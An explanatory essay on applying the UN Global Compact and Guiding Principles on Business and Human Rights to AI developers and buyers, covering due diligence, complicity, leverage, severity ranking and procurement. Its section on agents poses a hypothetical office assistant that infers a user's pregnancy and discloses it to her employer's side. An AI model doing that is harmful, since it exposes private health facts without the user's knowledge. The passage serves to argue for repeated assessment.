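# The UN Global Compact and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, applied to AI

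## What the Global Compact and the Guiding Principles ask of a company

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary initiative whose participants, mostly companies, commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on how governments and companies should prevent business from harming people's rights and remedy any harm that occurs. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, endorsed them in 2011. Both texts predate the current AI industry, but they apply in every sector, including to laboratories that train language models and insurers that buy them.

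The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) sets a minimum list of human rights that companies must respect. The list covers the rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948, the two 1966 treaties that turned the Declaration into binding law for states, and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) on forced labour, child labour, discrimination at work and the freedom to form unions. A company may not pick only the rights that suit its trade because, according to the commentary in the *Guiding Principles*, a business can affect virtually any of them, even if some are at greater risk in one industry than in another.

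### The Global Compact

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Compact to business leaders at Davos in early 1999. He asked companies to "uphold and respect human rights" in their own practices and to avoid complicity in abuses, and these two ideas became the Compact's human rights principles. He also told the executives not to wait for every country to pass laws (United Nations, 1999). Nearly 50 companies took part in the launch on 26 July 2000 (UN Global Compact, 2025). The Compact has over 23,000 participating companies, according to its strategy for 2026–2030.

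The Global Compact began with nine principles on human rights, labour and the environment (Al Bawaba, *Annan to Urge Ethical Norms on US Business Leaders at Davos Forum*, 2001), and one on corruption was added later. The first two concern human rights. Principle 1 asks companies to "support and respect" internationally recognised human rights, as the UN Global Compact explains in *Principle One*. Principle 2, which it explains in *Principle Two*, asks them to avoid complicity in abuses of those rights.

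A company joins when its chief executive writes to the UN Secretary-General to embrace the principles. The Compact turns away companies under UN sanctions, companies the UN bars as suppliers on ethical grounds, and companies that earn money from landmines, cluster bombs or tobacco production. It has no such rule for surveillance technology or AI. The UN Global Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the organisation as "more like a guide dog than a watch dog". It requires a yearly report but does not police what participants do or judge their performance.

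### The Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles followed a stronger proposal that failed. An expert body under the UN's former Commission on Human Rights had drafted Norms that would have placed the treaty duties of states directly on companies. Business groups and human rights organisations fought over the draft, few governments backed it, and the Commission declined to act. In 2005 the Commission instead created the post of Special Representative on business and human rights, which went to John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard. In his final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, Ruggie (2011) counted 47 international consultations, and site visits in more than 20 countries. Ten companies tested whether the due diligence provisions were workable.

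Ruggie arranged the principles under three pillars:

- **The state duty to protect.** Governments must protect people against abuse by third parties, companies included, through laws, policies and courts.
- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Companies should avoid infringing on the rights of others, and should address harm in which they are involved.
- **Access to remedy.** People whom business has harmed need effective redress, through the courts and through other channels.

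The change from "duty" to "responsibility" is deliberate. In his 2008 framework report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ruggie argued that companies are specialised economic organs, not democratic public institutions, so their responsibilities should not simply mirror those of states. He saw this mirroring as the mistake in the draft Norms.

The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law. The state duty to protect restates governments' existing legal obligations. The corporate responsibility to respect is a standard of expected conduct, and national law largely decides whether a company that falls short of it is liable. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), a guide that the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) prepared with Ruggie, states that the responsibility is not optional, goes beyond compliance with local law, and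 applies whether or not a company has made a pledge. A developer of AI systems that stays out of the Global Compact therefore has the same baseline responsibility as one that joins.

Ruggie wrote the Guiding Principles and helped create the Compact. He was the UN's assistant secretary-general for strategic planning when Annan conceived the Compact, and in January 2001 he was already speaking to the press as Annan's adviser on it. *Statement on the passing of John Ruggie (1944–2021)*, by the Compact's chief executive, Ojiambo (2021), credits him with a "pivotal role" in its founding, alongside Annan and Georg Kell, and with contributions to its ten principles. Walt's *In memory of John G. Ruggie* calls him the Compact's "intellectual architect", but adds that Ruggie always gave Annan the main credit. Both sources are tributes, which tend to be generous. Ruggie's close involvement is not in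 doubt, but his exact share in the wording is harder to establish.

OHCHR remains the UN office that explains the Guiding Principles and supports their use. The Human Rights Council set up the Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, in 2011 to promote the principles and advise on their meaning. The B-Tech Project is OHCHR's programme for applying the principles to technology companies. Its work includes a forum, described in UN Today, where the biggest firms compare practices, and a set of papers on generative AI.

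### How "respect" and "support" fit together

Within weeks of the Council's vote, the Compact and OHCHR published a joint note, *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011, updated 2014), on how the two texts relate. They treat the Guiding Principles as the working detail behind Principles 1 and 2. The Guiding Principles set out the policies and procedures a company needs to meet the Compact's one-line commitment to respect human rights, and to show that it does. "Respect" in Principle 1 therefore means the same as the corporate responsibility to respect in the Guiding Principles.

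Participants in the Compact have committed to supporting human rights in addition to respecting them. This means making a positive contribution, especially in ways relevant to their business. They can do this through their products, philanthropy, speaking up on public policy, or partnerships with others. The Guiding Principles have no equivalent requirement. OHCHR acknowledges a continuing debate over whether some companies, in some situations, have a responsibility to promote rights as well as respect them, but leaves the question outside the Guiding Principles because these set a minimum for all businesses everywhere.

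A company cannot make up for failing to respect human rights by supporting them in other ways. OHCHR says that human rights have no equivalent of the carbon offset. If a developer donates translation software to refugee agencies and also sells a recruitment model that screens out disabled applicants, the donation may be worthwhile, but it does not reduce the company's responsibility to those applicants. The UN Global Compact also says, in its explanation of Principle 1, that support complements respect and never replaces it.

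### From policy commitment to remedy

A company begins by publishing a policy commitment approved at its most senior level. It then carries out human rights due diligence, which means assessing actual and potential harms, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and communicating what it has done. Where the company has caused or contributed to harm, it provides remedy or cooperates in providing it. It should also run or join a grievance mechanism through which people who say they were harmed can complain.

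Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for its harms to people's rights. It concerns risks to other people, whereas ordinary due diligence, such as the checks made before buying another firm, mainly concerns risks to the business itself. The commentary to the Guiding Principles calls for assessment before a new activity or relationship begins, before major decisions such as a product launch, when conditions change, and at intervals for as long as the activity lasts. Companies should consult the people who may be affected, or credible experts where that is impossible. Due diligence done well may help a company defend itself in court, but it does not automatically protect the company from liability.

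The Guiding Principles ask a company to address the most severe harms first. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how far anyone can restore them to their previous position. One of these can be enough to make a harm severe. Ordinary risk assessment weighs the gravity of an event against its probability, whereas OHCHR makes severity the predominant factor, so an improbable harm that nobody could undo may take priority over a likely one that an apology and a refund would remedy. Severity also matters more than a company's size. OHCHR gives the example of a mineral trader with fewer than ten staff that buys from a conflict zone and needs safeguards in proportion to that danger. A small AI start-up with a very large number of users is in much the same position.

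Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of another party that is causing harm. It may come from a contract, the other party's dependence on the company's product, or joint action with other companies. A company should use the leverage it has, or look for ways to gain some if it has none. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. Leaving is harder when the relationship provides something essential that the company cannot get elsewhere. In that case, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before deciding whether to stay.

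### Complicity, and the three forms of involvement

The two texts classify a company's involvement in harm differently. The Compact's Principle 2 concerns complicity, or being implicated in an abuse that someone else commits. The UN Global Compact explains that complicity generally has two elements: an act or omission that helps another party carry out the abuse, and knowledge that it could help. The Compact distinguishes three kinds of accusation. Direct complicity is supplying goods or services that the company knows will be used for the abuse. Beneficial complicity is gaining from an abuse without having assisted it. Silent complicity is staying silent or inactive when abuse is systematic or continuous. The last two do not fit the two-element definition well, since a company can benefit or stay silent without having helped anyone.

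The Guiding Principles start from the company's connection to the harm, and the connection determines the response. The examples below are OHCHR's.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Contribute | An internet company gives user data to a government, which uses it to prosecute dissidents | End its own contribution and use leverage to reduce what harm remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
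| Directly linked | Clinics use a manufacturer's MRI machines to screen for female foetuses, which facilitates their abortion | Use leverage, try to increase it, or consider ending the relationship | No requirement, though the company may take part |

Suppose a developer sells facial recognition software to a city police force for finding missing children. The police instead run it on footage of a peaceful demonstration and arrest the people it identifies. This is product misuse, which *Addressing Adverse Human Rights Impacts Connected to Product Misuse* defines as use for a purpose other than the intended application. If nothing in the design or the sale encouraged the misuse, the developer is directly linked to the harm, like the maker of the MRI machines, because its customer used its product to do the harm. The developer did not cause the harm or contribute to it.

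The developer in this case is not complicit, because complicity requires knowledge and it did not know what the police would do. Under the Guiding Principles, it still has to press the police to stop, perhaps by withholding updates or insisting on new contract terms. It should also have considered the danger before the sale, since due diligence covers customers as well as suppliers. OHCHR devoted a separate paper to this issue in technology, OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020).

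If the developer learns of the arrests, then renews the licence and sends an engineer to tune the software for crowds, it is knowingly helping. This is direct complicity under the Compact and a contribution under the Guiding Principles, and the developer shares in the responsibility for remedy. Claiming ignorance might not protect it. Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"*, reviewed how international criminal courts treat people who aid a crime and found that judges infer knowledge from circumstances. After the Second World War, they looked at records of meetings and at unusually large orders for harmful chemicals. The helper need not have wanted the crime to happen. Those courts tried individuals, and Ruggie warned against carelessly applying their standards to companies, but a police tender that specified footage of demonstrations would make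 it harder for any supplier to claim ignorance.

The harder case lies in between, when the developer hears about the arrests and simply keeps sending routine updates. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's activities include its omissions, so long inaction arguably turns a direct link into a contribution. The text gives no threshold for when that happens, even though the responsibility to provide remedy begins once a company contributes to harm.

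When a company's product plays no part in an abuse, complicity can cover more than the Guiding Principles do. The same police force might never use the software on demonstrators but beat them in the street year after year, while the developer stays silent. The force is a customer, but the beatings would have no evident link to the developer's operations, products or services, and the Guiding Principles require such a link. Campaigners could still allege silent complicity. If the police broke up a lawful protest outside the developer's offices, campaigners could also allege beneficial complicity, though the Guiding Principles might apply there too because of the protest's connection with the company's operations.

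This additional reach mostly concerns reputation. The Compact calls silent complicity the most controversial type and the least likely to lead to legal liability, and says that merely being present and paying taxes in a country with grave abuses does not make a company complicit. Accusations can still lead investors to sell. Norway's government pension fund sold its holding in Wal-Mart in 2006 because of the risk that its investment would contribute to serious or systematic rights violations. Accusations of indirect involvement are also common, making up 41 per cent of the 320 allegations against companies in an OHCHR survey that Ruggie cites.

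Complicity requires another party to commit the abuse, so it doesn't cover abuses a company commits itself. If the developer exposes its own staff to unsafe working conditions, it is not complicit. Under the Guiding Principles, this counts as causing harm, and for a Compact participant it falls under "respect" in Principle 1.

### Why Ruggie rejected "sphere of influence"

The Compact originally used another concept, the "sphere of influence", to mark how far a company's responsibilities extend. It drew this as a set of circles, with employees at the centre and suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments further out. Influence, and by implication responsibility, weakened with each circle. The draft Norms then used the phrase to define legal obligations, treating a company's sphere like the territory over which a state has jurisdiction. The Commission asked Ruggie to clarify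 the concept, and in 2008 he concluded that it could not serve as a test of the responsibility to respect.

Ruggie's main objection was that "influence" covers two different things. One is impact, where the company's activities or relationships are causing harm. The other is leverage over somebody else who is causing harm or could prevent it. Impact clearly falls within the responsibility to respect. Ruggie argued that basing responsibility on leverage assumes that "can implies ought", and would make a company answerable for abuses it had no causal connection to, merely because it was powerful enough to intervene. He also did not think it desirable for companies to act wherever they have influence, especially over governments.

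He also saw room for manipulation, since a government could neglect its own duties in the expectation that public pressure would push a rich company into performing them. He further objected that a company's closeness to people is a poor guide to whether it can harm them. An internet provider that violates its users' privacy can endanger people across the world, far outside the inner circles. This objection applies at least as strongly to an AI model that people use from a distance.

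Ruggie considered "control" and "causation" as replacements but found them too narrow, because a company could then ignore suppliers it does not legally control or abuses it contributes to only indirectly. He proposed instead that companies examine the countries where they operate, the effects of their own activities there, and the relationships connected with those activities. Under the Guiding Principles, leverage still helps determine what a company should do about a harm it is involved in, but not whether it is involved. A company with little leverage cannot use that as a reason to do nothing.

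Ruggie did think the phrase "sphere of influence" was useful for companies looking for opportunities to do good, and the Compact still uses it that way. Its explanation of Principle 1 treats promoting human rights within a company's sphere of influence as a form of support. But in its answers to frequently asked questions, the Compact expects participants to work towards all ten principles throughout their "operations and sphere of influence", without distinguishing support from respect. A developer that took this as the limit of its responsibility to respect human rights could overlook distant users and the people its customers use the product on. The better reading is that the Guiding Principles set out what respect requires, since the joint note refers participants to them on that question.

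## Due diligence by companies that develop AI

The Guiding Principles contain no provisions specific to AI. In November 2023, after six months of research and consultation, the B-Tech Project published three papers on how the Principles apply to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) introduces a foundational paper on responsible development and deployment, a taxonomy of human rights risks, and an overview of company practice.

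The taxonomy treats the harms of generative AI as risks to internationally agreed human rights, which changes what a developer looks for. If a chatbot reveals someone's home address, engineers may log it as memorised training data, whereas a human rights assessor would record a threat to that person's privacy, and perhaps their safety, and consider who is most exposed. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) builds on the B-Tech papers and sorts the main risks into six groups: equality and non-discrimination; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought and opinion.

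B-Tech addresses companies that supply AI knowledge and resources, companies active in the life cycle of an AI system, and companies that use or operate one. It asks governments to combine regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. It asks companies that build advanced foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products are built, to carry out thorough human rights due diligence. It expects this to support risk management along the rest of the value chain.

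BSR is more cautious about how much foundation model developers can do. These developers often do not know how customers will use a model, so fully mitigating its risks at that stage may be neither possible nor appropriate. Companies closer to the final use can see the risks better, but many are small and lack the staff or technical skill to address them. The two positions are compatible if the foundation model developer passes on what it learns and keeps helping after the sale. BSR is a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It based its assessment partly on unpublished work for companies, which outsiders cannot check.

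The Global Compact is linked to this work mainly through referrals. Its *Responsible AI Navigator*, an online collection of courses and guidance, recommends B-Tech's material to companies that want to build human rights into product design and risk management. It lists the material among resources from the Compact and "expert partners" but describes no joint programme with B-Tech. The Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) credits BSR, the non-profit Shift and GNI itself with supporting the three papers, and does not mention the Compact.

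### The 2025 OHCHR report and the OECD guidance

In 2025 OHCHR presented a report to the Human Rights Council on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies and AI (A/HRC/59/32). According to *United Nations*, a summary of the report by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR gave particular attention to work, raising the fragmentation of labour markets and the often exploitative conditions of people who prepare data for AI. It recommended that states require due diligence throughout the AI life cycle, and that companies set up grievance mechanisms and report openly on their risks. It also asked investors to favour companies that respect human rights when developing and using AI.

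The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance helps multinational companies apply two voluntary standards, the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises and its AI Principles. Its six steps closely follow the process in the Guiding Principles, from policy commitment to remedy.

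The OECD addresses three groups of companies: those that supply inputs for AI, those that take an active part in an AI system's life cycle, and those that use AI in their business. Its description of the industry differs from BSR's mainly in how much it covers beyond software.

| Company | OECD group | BSR category |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Supplier of inputs | Supplier |
| Chip maker | Supplier of inputs | Outside the assessment |
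| Investor | Supplier of inputs | Adjacent to the value chain |
| Maker of a foundation model | Active in the life cycle | Foundation model developer |
| Maker of an app built on that model | Active in the life cycle | Downstream developer |
| Bank that offers customers a bought chatbot | User | Deployer |

One company can fill several roles. BSR classes OpenAI as a supplier, a foundation model developer and a deployer, so OpenAI would need to examine its involvement in each.

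The OECD says that companies which properly follow existing AI risk frameworks will already meet many of its expectations. It sees its guidance as adding mainly to what those frameworks say about consulting affected people and providing remedy, which they cover less fully. OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger text, agrees that the guidance covers steps missing from many parallel laws and standards, but complains that the OECD only implies these gaps. This seems a little harsh, since the OECD's executive summary mentions both consultation and remedy, though the summary does not say which frameworks fall short.

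OECD Watch's more serious complaint is that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or give detailed examples. A developer could follow all six steps and still miss a harm it had not thought to look for. B-Tech's taxonomy helps identify generative AI's harms to human rights, so a developer has good reason to use it alongside the guidance.

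### Mapping uses and consulting the people affected

A developer first needs to work out how people will use its system and whom it could hurt. This is fairly simple for a recruitment tool and much harder for a foundation model. Even so, the developer of a foundation model knows what data it bought, which customers have signed up, what uses it advertises, and how people have misused similar models.

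The map should include people who never use the product, such as the workers who label its training data and the people whose photographs users upload. It should also cover the countries where the product will be sold. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that speakers at a July 2026 panel said most AI products reaching African, Asian and Latin American markets come from elsewhere, with little allowance for local rules, data or labour markets. Pria Chetty, the organisation's executive director, warned that a product can comply fully where it was designed and still fail the community that receives it.

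The developer should then check this map with people who might be harmed. No company can consult hundreds of millions of users, so it makes sense to start with those who face the greatest danger. Before releasing an image generator, for example, a developer could ask organisations that support victims of sexual image abuse how abusers find their targets and share the results. The engineers could then change the filters while changes are still easy to make. People consulted after the design is final can usually no longer affect it.

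The OECD guidance calls for meaningful engagement at every step, so one meeting before launch is not enough. At the July panel, the organisation Women at the Table argued that people outside companies need a shared understanding of technical and human rights terms to press for better compliance. A developer can help by explaining in ordinary language what its model does and which choices remain open.

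### Ranking the harms

A developer that properly maps how its AI is used will find more problems than it can fix at once. According to BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, human rights assessments judge the severity of each impact using a method drawn from the Guiding Principles. The following example and its figures are invented.

A company runs an app that captions videos and edits photographs. An update puts captions in the wrong language for 1 million users, some of whom rely on them to follow the news. The company can restore the captions within a day. In the same week, it learns that users have made fake sexual images of 200 real people and posted them online. The company has only one emergency team and must decide which problem the team should handle first.

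| | Wrong captions | Fabricated sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Minor, with a short loss of access to information | Serious, with a violation of privacy and a danger of harassment |
| People affected | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Can the company put it right? | Yes, with a software fix | Only partly, since copies may survive |
| Expected cost to the company | $3 million, at $3 per user | $400,000, at $2,000 per victim |

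The captions come first in a ranking by headcount, because they affect 5,000 times as many people. They also come first in a ranking by cost to the company, because the refunds come to more than seven times what the company expects to spend on the victims. The images come first in a ranking by severity, because the harm to each victim is far graver and no later payment or software update can guarantee that every copy disappears. The images are also more urgent, because they may have spread to many more sites by tomorrow, while the captions will be just as easy to repair then.

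The number of people affected still matters. If the fault had exposed the private messages of 1,000,000 users, the decision would be much harder, because the harm would be widespread and serious and the company could not make the messages private again. The Guiding Principles give no formula for weighing gravity against numbers. Multiplying a gravity score by the number of victims would give false precision, because the result would depend on the scale the company chose. If the company scored the captions 1 and the images 100, the captions would come first, but if it scored the images 10,000, the images would come first.

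The ranking by cost could change if one of the 200 victims were famous, because the company might then expect lawsuits and lost subscribers and send its team to the images first. That would be the right choice, but the reason for it gives less protection to the other 199. Ranking by severity gives all 200 equal priority. The company should still fix the captions, since dealing with the more severe harm first does not excuse it from dealing with the lesser one.

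### Acting in design and release

Once it has ranked the harms, the developer must change the product. In the invented case, it could block edits that sexualise photographs of real people, remove the feature until the block works, and help victims get copies taken down. It should also have looked for this misuse before release. If testing shows that the safeguards fail, the developer should delay the feature.

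A single safeguard is rarely enough to prevent a harm. In BSR's example, preventing a chatbot from producing hate speech may require better filters in the application, further training of the foundation model, and the removal of harmful content from the datasets. Different companies often control the application, the model, and the datasets. Retraining a model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to press its data vendors for better records and cleaner data before training begins. It has considerable leverage over these vendors because it buys from them directly.

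Safeguards can also harm people's rights. A filter that blocks all nudity could stop a patient from finding pictures of breast cancer symptoms. The developer should test what its filter wrongly blocks as well as what it misses, and ask the people who lose access whether a narrower filter would work.

Companies have to turn these findings into engineering work. *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2026) recommends that policy and engineering teams share responsibility for safeguards and follow a repeatable process from concept to deployment. Chetty similarly wants human rights obligations included in the technical and performance specifications that product teams already write. This is more practical than a separate statement of values, because a team can test a product against a specification and refuse to release it if it fails.

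The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) describes a large technology company that uses due diligence in decisions throughout a product's life and publishes yearly reports on its safeguards and its oversight of sensitive uses. The Compact links this approach to safer launches, less misuse and greater consumer confidence. A case study can show how a company organises due diligence, but it is weak evidence that due diligence produced those results. B-Tech was still developing more detailed guidance in July 2026, when Research ICT Africa reported on its toolkit for the AI life cycle and its planned guide to due diligence on individual products.

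### Using leverage over customers

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* says a company should consider how it is involved in a harm and how much leverage it has when deciding how to respond. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can write limits into contracts, switch off features and suspend customers who break the rules. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it gives up most of that power. It therefore needs to think about leverage before release.

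Governments are especially difficult customers to influence. In 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

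The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one; the majority accepted the security argument. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

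These cases concern US law, and the comparison with the Guiding Principles is the author's own. Under the Guiding Principles, Anthropic was right to seek limits, because it saw that a customer might use its product to harm people and tried to prevent this. But its reported condition on surveillance protected only Americans. The Guiding Principles cover people of every nationality, so a developer that followed them would also have to consider mass surveillance of foreigners.

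The government's position also has some merit. Armed forces need to know that their equipment will work, and a supplier that can alter a model might disable it during an operation. Ruggie's reluctance to have companies press governments supports the government less than it might seem to, because Anthropic's product could have carried out the surveillance, which would link the company to the harm. Under the Guiding Principles, states should also promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from, which is hard to reconcile with penalising a supplier for requesting human rights safeguards. The Pentagon would argue that it acted because of the security risk, not the request.

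The dispute shows that leverage is a weaker safeguard when the customer is a state, which can punish a supplier in ways that a private customer cannot. A developer needs the power to restrict its model in order to prevent abuse, but the government treated Anthropic as a risk because it had that power. Developers could gain leverage by agreeing on common limits, within competition law, so that a government could not simply move to a more compliant supplier. Otherwise a developer may have to refuse the contract, which would end its own involvement but might do little for the people at risk if a competitor took its place.

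OECD Watch criticises the OECD guidance for failing to address governments as users of AI and as potential misusers of it in repressive states. OHCHR has since said, in a 2026 report described in CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, that states must themselves carry out continuous due diligence on AI, especially in policing, welfare, migration and military use. A developer could ask to see a government's assessment before signing a contract, and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

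### Tracking results, and why agents need repeated assessment

A developer should check whether its safeguards reduce harm. In the invented image case, the number of blocked requests would be a poor measure because it could rise if more people attempted abuse. The developer would learn more from the number of new victims, the time it takes to remove an image, and what victims say about the help they received. OHCHR's 2025 report also recommends monitoring whether measures against gender-related harm work, which matters here if most of the victims are women.

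AI agents make tracking more important. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or making purchases, often across several services. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports on a GNI discussion of how agents affect due diligence, where Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) explained that agents can share data between services and delegate tasks to other agents. ECNL concludes that due diligence must continue throughout an agent's life, because the agent changes as it accumulates memory, gains access to new tools and is put to new uses.

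Suppose a developer assesses an office assistant that can only read a user's calendar, finds a modest privacy risk and releases the product. Three months later the assistant gains access to email and, later, to past conversations. It can now combine a clinic appointment, a pharmacy receipt and a question about parental leave, and infer that the user is pregnant. If it then explains a cancelled meeting to a manager's assistant, it may disclose the pregnancy to her employer. The original assessment may have been accurate, but it covered a version without access to email or past conversations.

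The user's consent has the same limitation. She agreed to let the assistant read her calendar, but may not have expected it to draw conclusions about her health or pass them on. She may never learn how her manager found out, which would make it hard for her to complain. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles with up to 85 per cent accuracy, even when the profiles were anonymised. The research shows that language models can use scattered details to infer facts that a person never stated, but it does not address harm by agents in ordinary use.

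The Guiding Principles call for a new assessment when conditions change. With most products, a company can tie this to its own decisions, such as releasing a new version or entering a new market. But an AI agent's memory grows through everyday use, and a customer can connect the agent to a new tool without telling the developer. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance which changes will prompt a new assessment. It could reassess an agent before extending the agent's memory, when customers connect the agent to health or financial records, or when the agent begins to delegate tasks to other companies' agents. It also needs to conduct regular reviews to find other changes.

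Wisniak recommends assessing AI agents by specific use and sector, because they range from agents that book haircuts to groups of agents that probe government systems. She singles out policing and immigration enforcement for closer attention, since the most autonomous uses there tend to target people who are least able to resist. One example is a system that predicts whom to target, matches their faces or fingerprints, and manages the resulting cases with little human involvement. An early mistake could affect a person at every later stage, so the developer would need to test the whole system as well as each part.

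Monitoring an AI agent for misuse of personal information creates a privacy risk, because the developer may want to read records full of that information. The developer could reduce this risk by testing with invented users, keeping real records only briefly, and restricting who can open them. It should include the monitoring system in its due diligence, since a leak from that system could expose the people it was meant to protect.

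## Due diligence by companies that buy and use AI

A company that buys an AI system is responsible for how it uses the system. The Guiding Principles cover a company's own activities as well as its business relationships, and using a purchased system is one of its own activities. For example, an employer that rejects an applicant based on an AI tool's recommendation is responsible for the rejection. The purchase contract can determine which company pays for a lawsuit, but it doesn't change whether the employer harmed the applicant.

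*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (A/HRC/59/53), a 2025 report to the Human Rights Council by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, is the main UN text on buyers of AI. The Working Group drew on interviews, consultations and written submissions from over 75 states, businesses, civil society organisations and academics. The report covers states and businesses that use AI without developing it, and deals mostly with narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Its advice therefore fits a credit-scoring tool better than a general assistant that staff use for many kinds of work.

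Many businesses were still in the early stages of identifying how the AI they buy and use affects human rights. The Working Group learned this from consultations with business representatives, so it gives no percentage. Companies that attend UN consultations are probably more interested in the subject than most, and the average company may be further behind.

Some companies try to pass the responsibility to others. The Working Group cites Spain's national football league, which was fined for allegedly failing to assess data protection risks before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities," the experts said when presenting their report, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence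 must be aligned with human rights*.

In *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights*, a short guide from April 2026, the UN Global Compact asks companies that buy technology to address human rights risks in how it was developed. Its Business and Human Rights Navigator, the free online resource that includes the guide, gives the example of low-paid data labelling. An insurer buying a claims system should ask about the people who labelled the system's data as well as the customers whose claims it will assess.

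### Listing the systems and setting a policy

A deployer has to know which AI systems it uses before it can assess them, and the Working Group found that businesses have little awareness of their own AI use. Compliance staff therefore need an inventory that includes each system before anyone complains about it. Purchasing records are the quickest source, but they miss AI features that a vendor adds to software the company already owns, as well as informal uses, such as a manager pasting CVs into a general assistant. Asking every department which decisions AI influences takes longer but catches both. The inventory should also cover recruitment agencies and other contractors that use AI on the company's behalf. techUK (2026) recommends a free framework for this mapping, the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs.

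The company then needs a policy. Some businesses write a separate one for AI, while others add AI to their existing human rights strategy. Either can work if the policy states who may approve a purchase and which uses the company rules out, and if the purchasing team has read it. The Working Group regards some uses as fundamentally incompatible with human rights, including remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and social scoring. It wants the international community to prohibit them, but a company can refuse to buy such systems now. The Working Group also recommends board-level oversight, particularly in high-risk fields such as healthcare and human resources.

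### Assessing the system with the people it affects

A company should assess an AI system before buying it, while it can still decide not to. The Working Group recommends first asking whether the system's purpose is compatible with respect for human rights. A tool that infers which workers are likely to join a union would fail this test, however accurate it was. The company then examines the data the system relies on and the setting where it will be used, since a tool that worked well for one workforce may work badly for another.

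Companies have to choose whom to consult. Staff who will operate the system are easy to reach, but they are rarely the people it will reject or monitor. The Working Group calls for the active involvement of workers, unions and groups at heightened risk, such as people with disabilities. It reports that IBM improved its hiring tools by involving stakeholders in testing them, but that account comes from another organisation's submission and includes no figures. The UN Global Compact acknowledges in the Navigator that pressure to innovate quickly may leave too little time for consultation. A company in that position can start with one limited use and consult properly before expanding it.

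The Compact's April guide tells companies to rank risks by "severity and likelihood". Severity comes first under the Guiding Principles, so a buyer should not give the two equal weight.

The Working Group also recommends asking people for consent before deploying AI systems. Consent protects a shopper who can decline personalised prices and still buy the goods, but it offers much less protection to a job applicant who must accept automated screening or withdraw. An employer could instead let applicants choose to be assessed without the tool, and check that those who do fare no worse.

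### Contract terms, and buyers with little leverage

A buyer can negotiate the vendor's standard terms or go elsewhere. The Working Group recommends putting human rights requirements into tenders and requiring vendors to cooperate in providing remedy. It also suggests asking for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for documents that help explain the system's results. A deployer would also benefit from the right to run its own tests, access to records of individual decisions, and notice before the vendor changes the model, because it needs terms like these to check a vendor's promise of "responsible AI".

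Vendors may reply that their methods are trade secrets. The Working Group thinks transparency should take precedence, especially where the risk to human rights is high. Vendors have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since competitors could copy a disclosed method and applicants could learn to game it. An independent auditor bound to confidentiality could examine the system without making it public. New York City already requires independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions, and the Working Group considers such audits suitable for AI more generally.

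A small company may be unable to negotiate any of this. For example, a bakery chain that pays a few hundred dollars a month for scheduling software cannot make a large developer rewrite its contract. Even dominant buyers face many questions about which forms of leverage work best, according to Shift's *Using leverage in business relationships to reduce human rights risks*. The Guiding Principles still apply to small firms, though the Working Group recognises that these firms often adopt AI to save money and lack the expertise to understand it.

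The Working Group mainly proposes that companies act together. Many buy from the same few developers, so they can share what they learn about a product and make joint demands. The Working Group cites the Responsible Business Alliance, whose more than 250 member companies have access to shared tools and guidelines on AI ethics, and a business council on AI ethics that works with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. These examples show that companies are willing to cooperate, but the Working Group cites no case in which a developer changed its product because of this pressure. It therefore remains uncertain how much influence companies gain by acting together.

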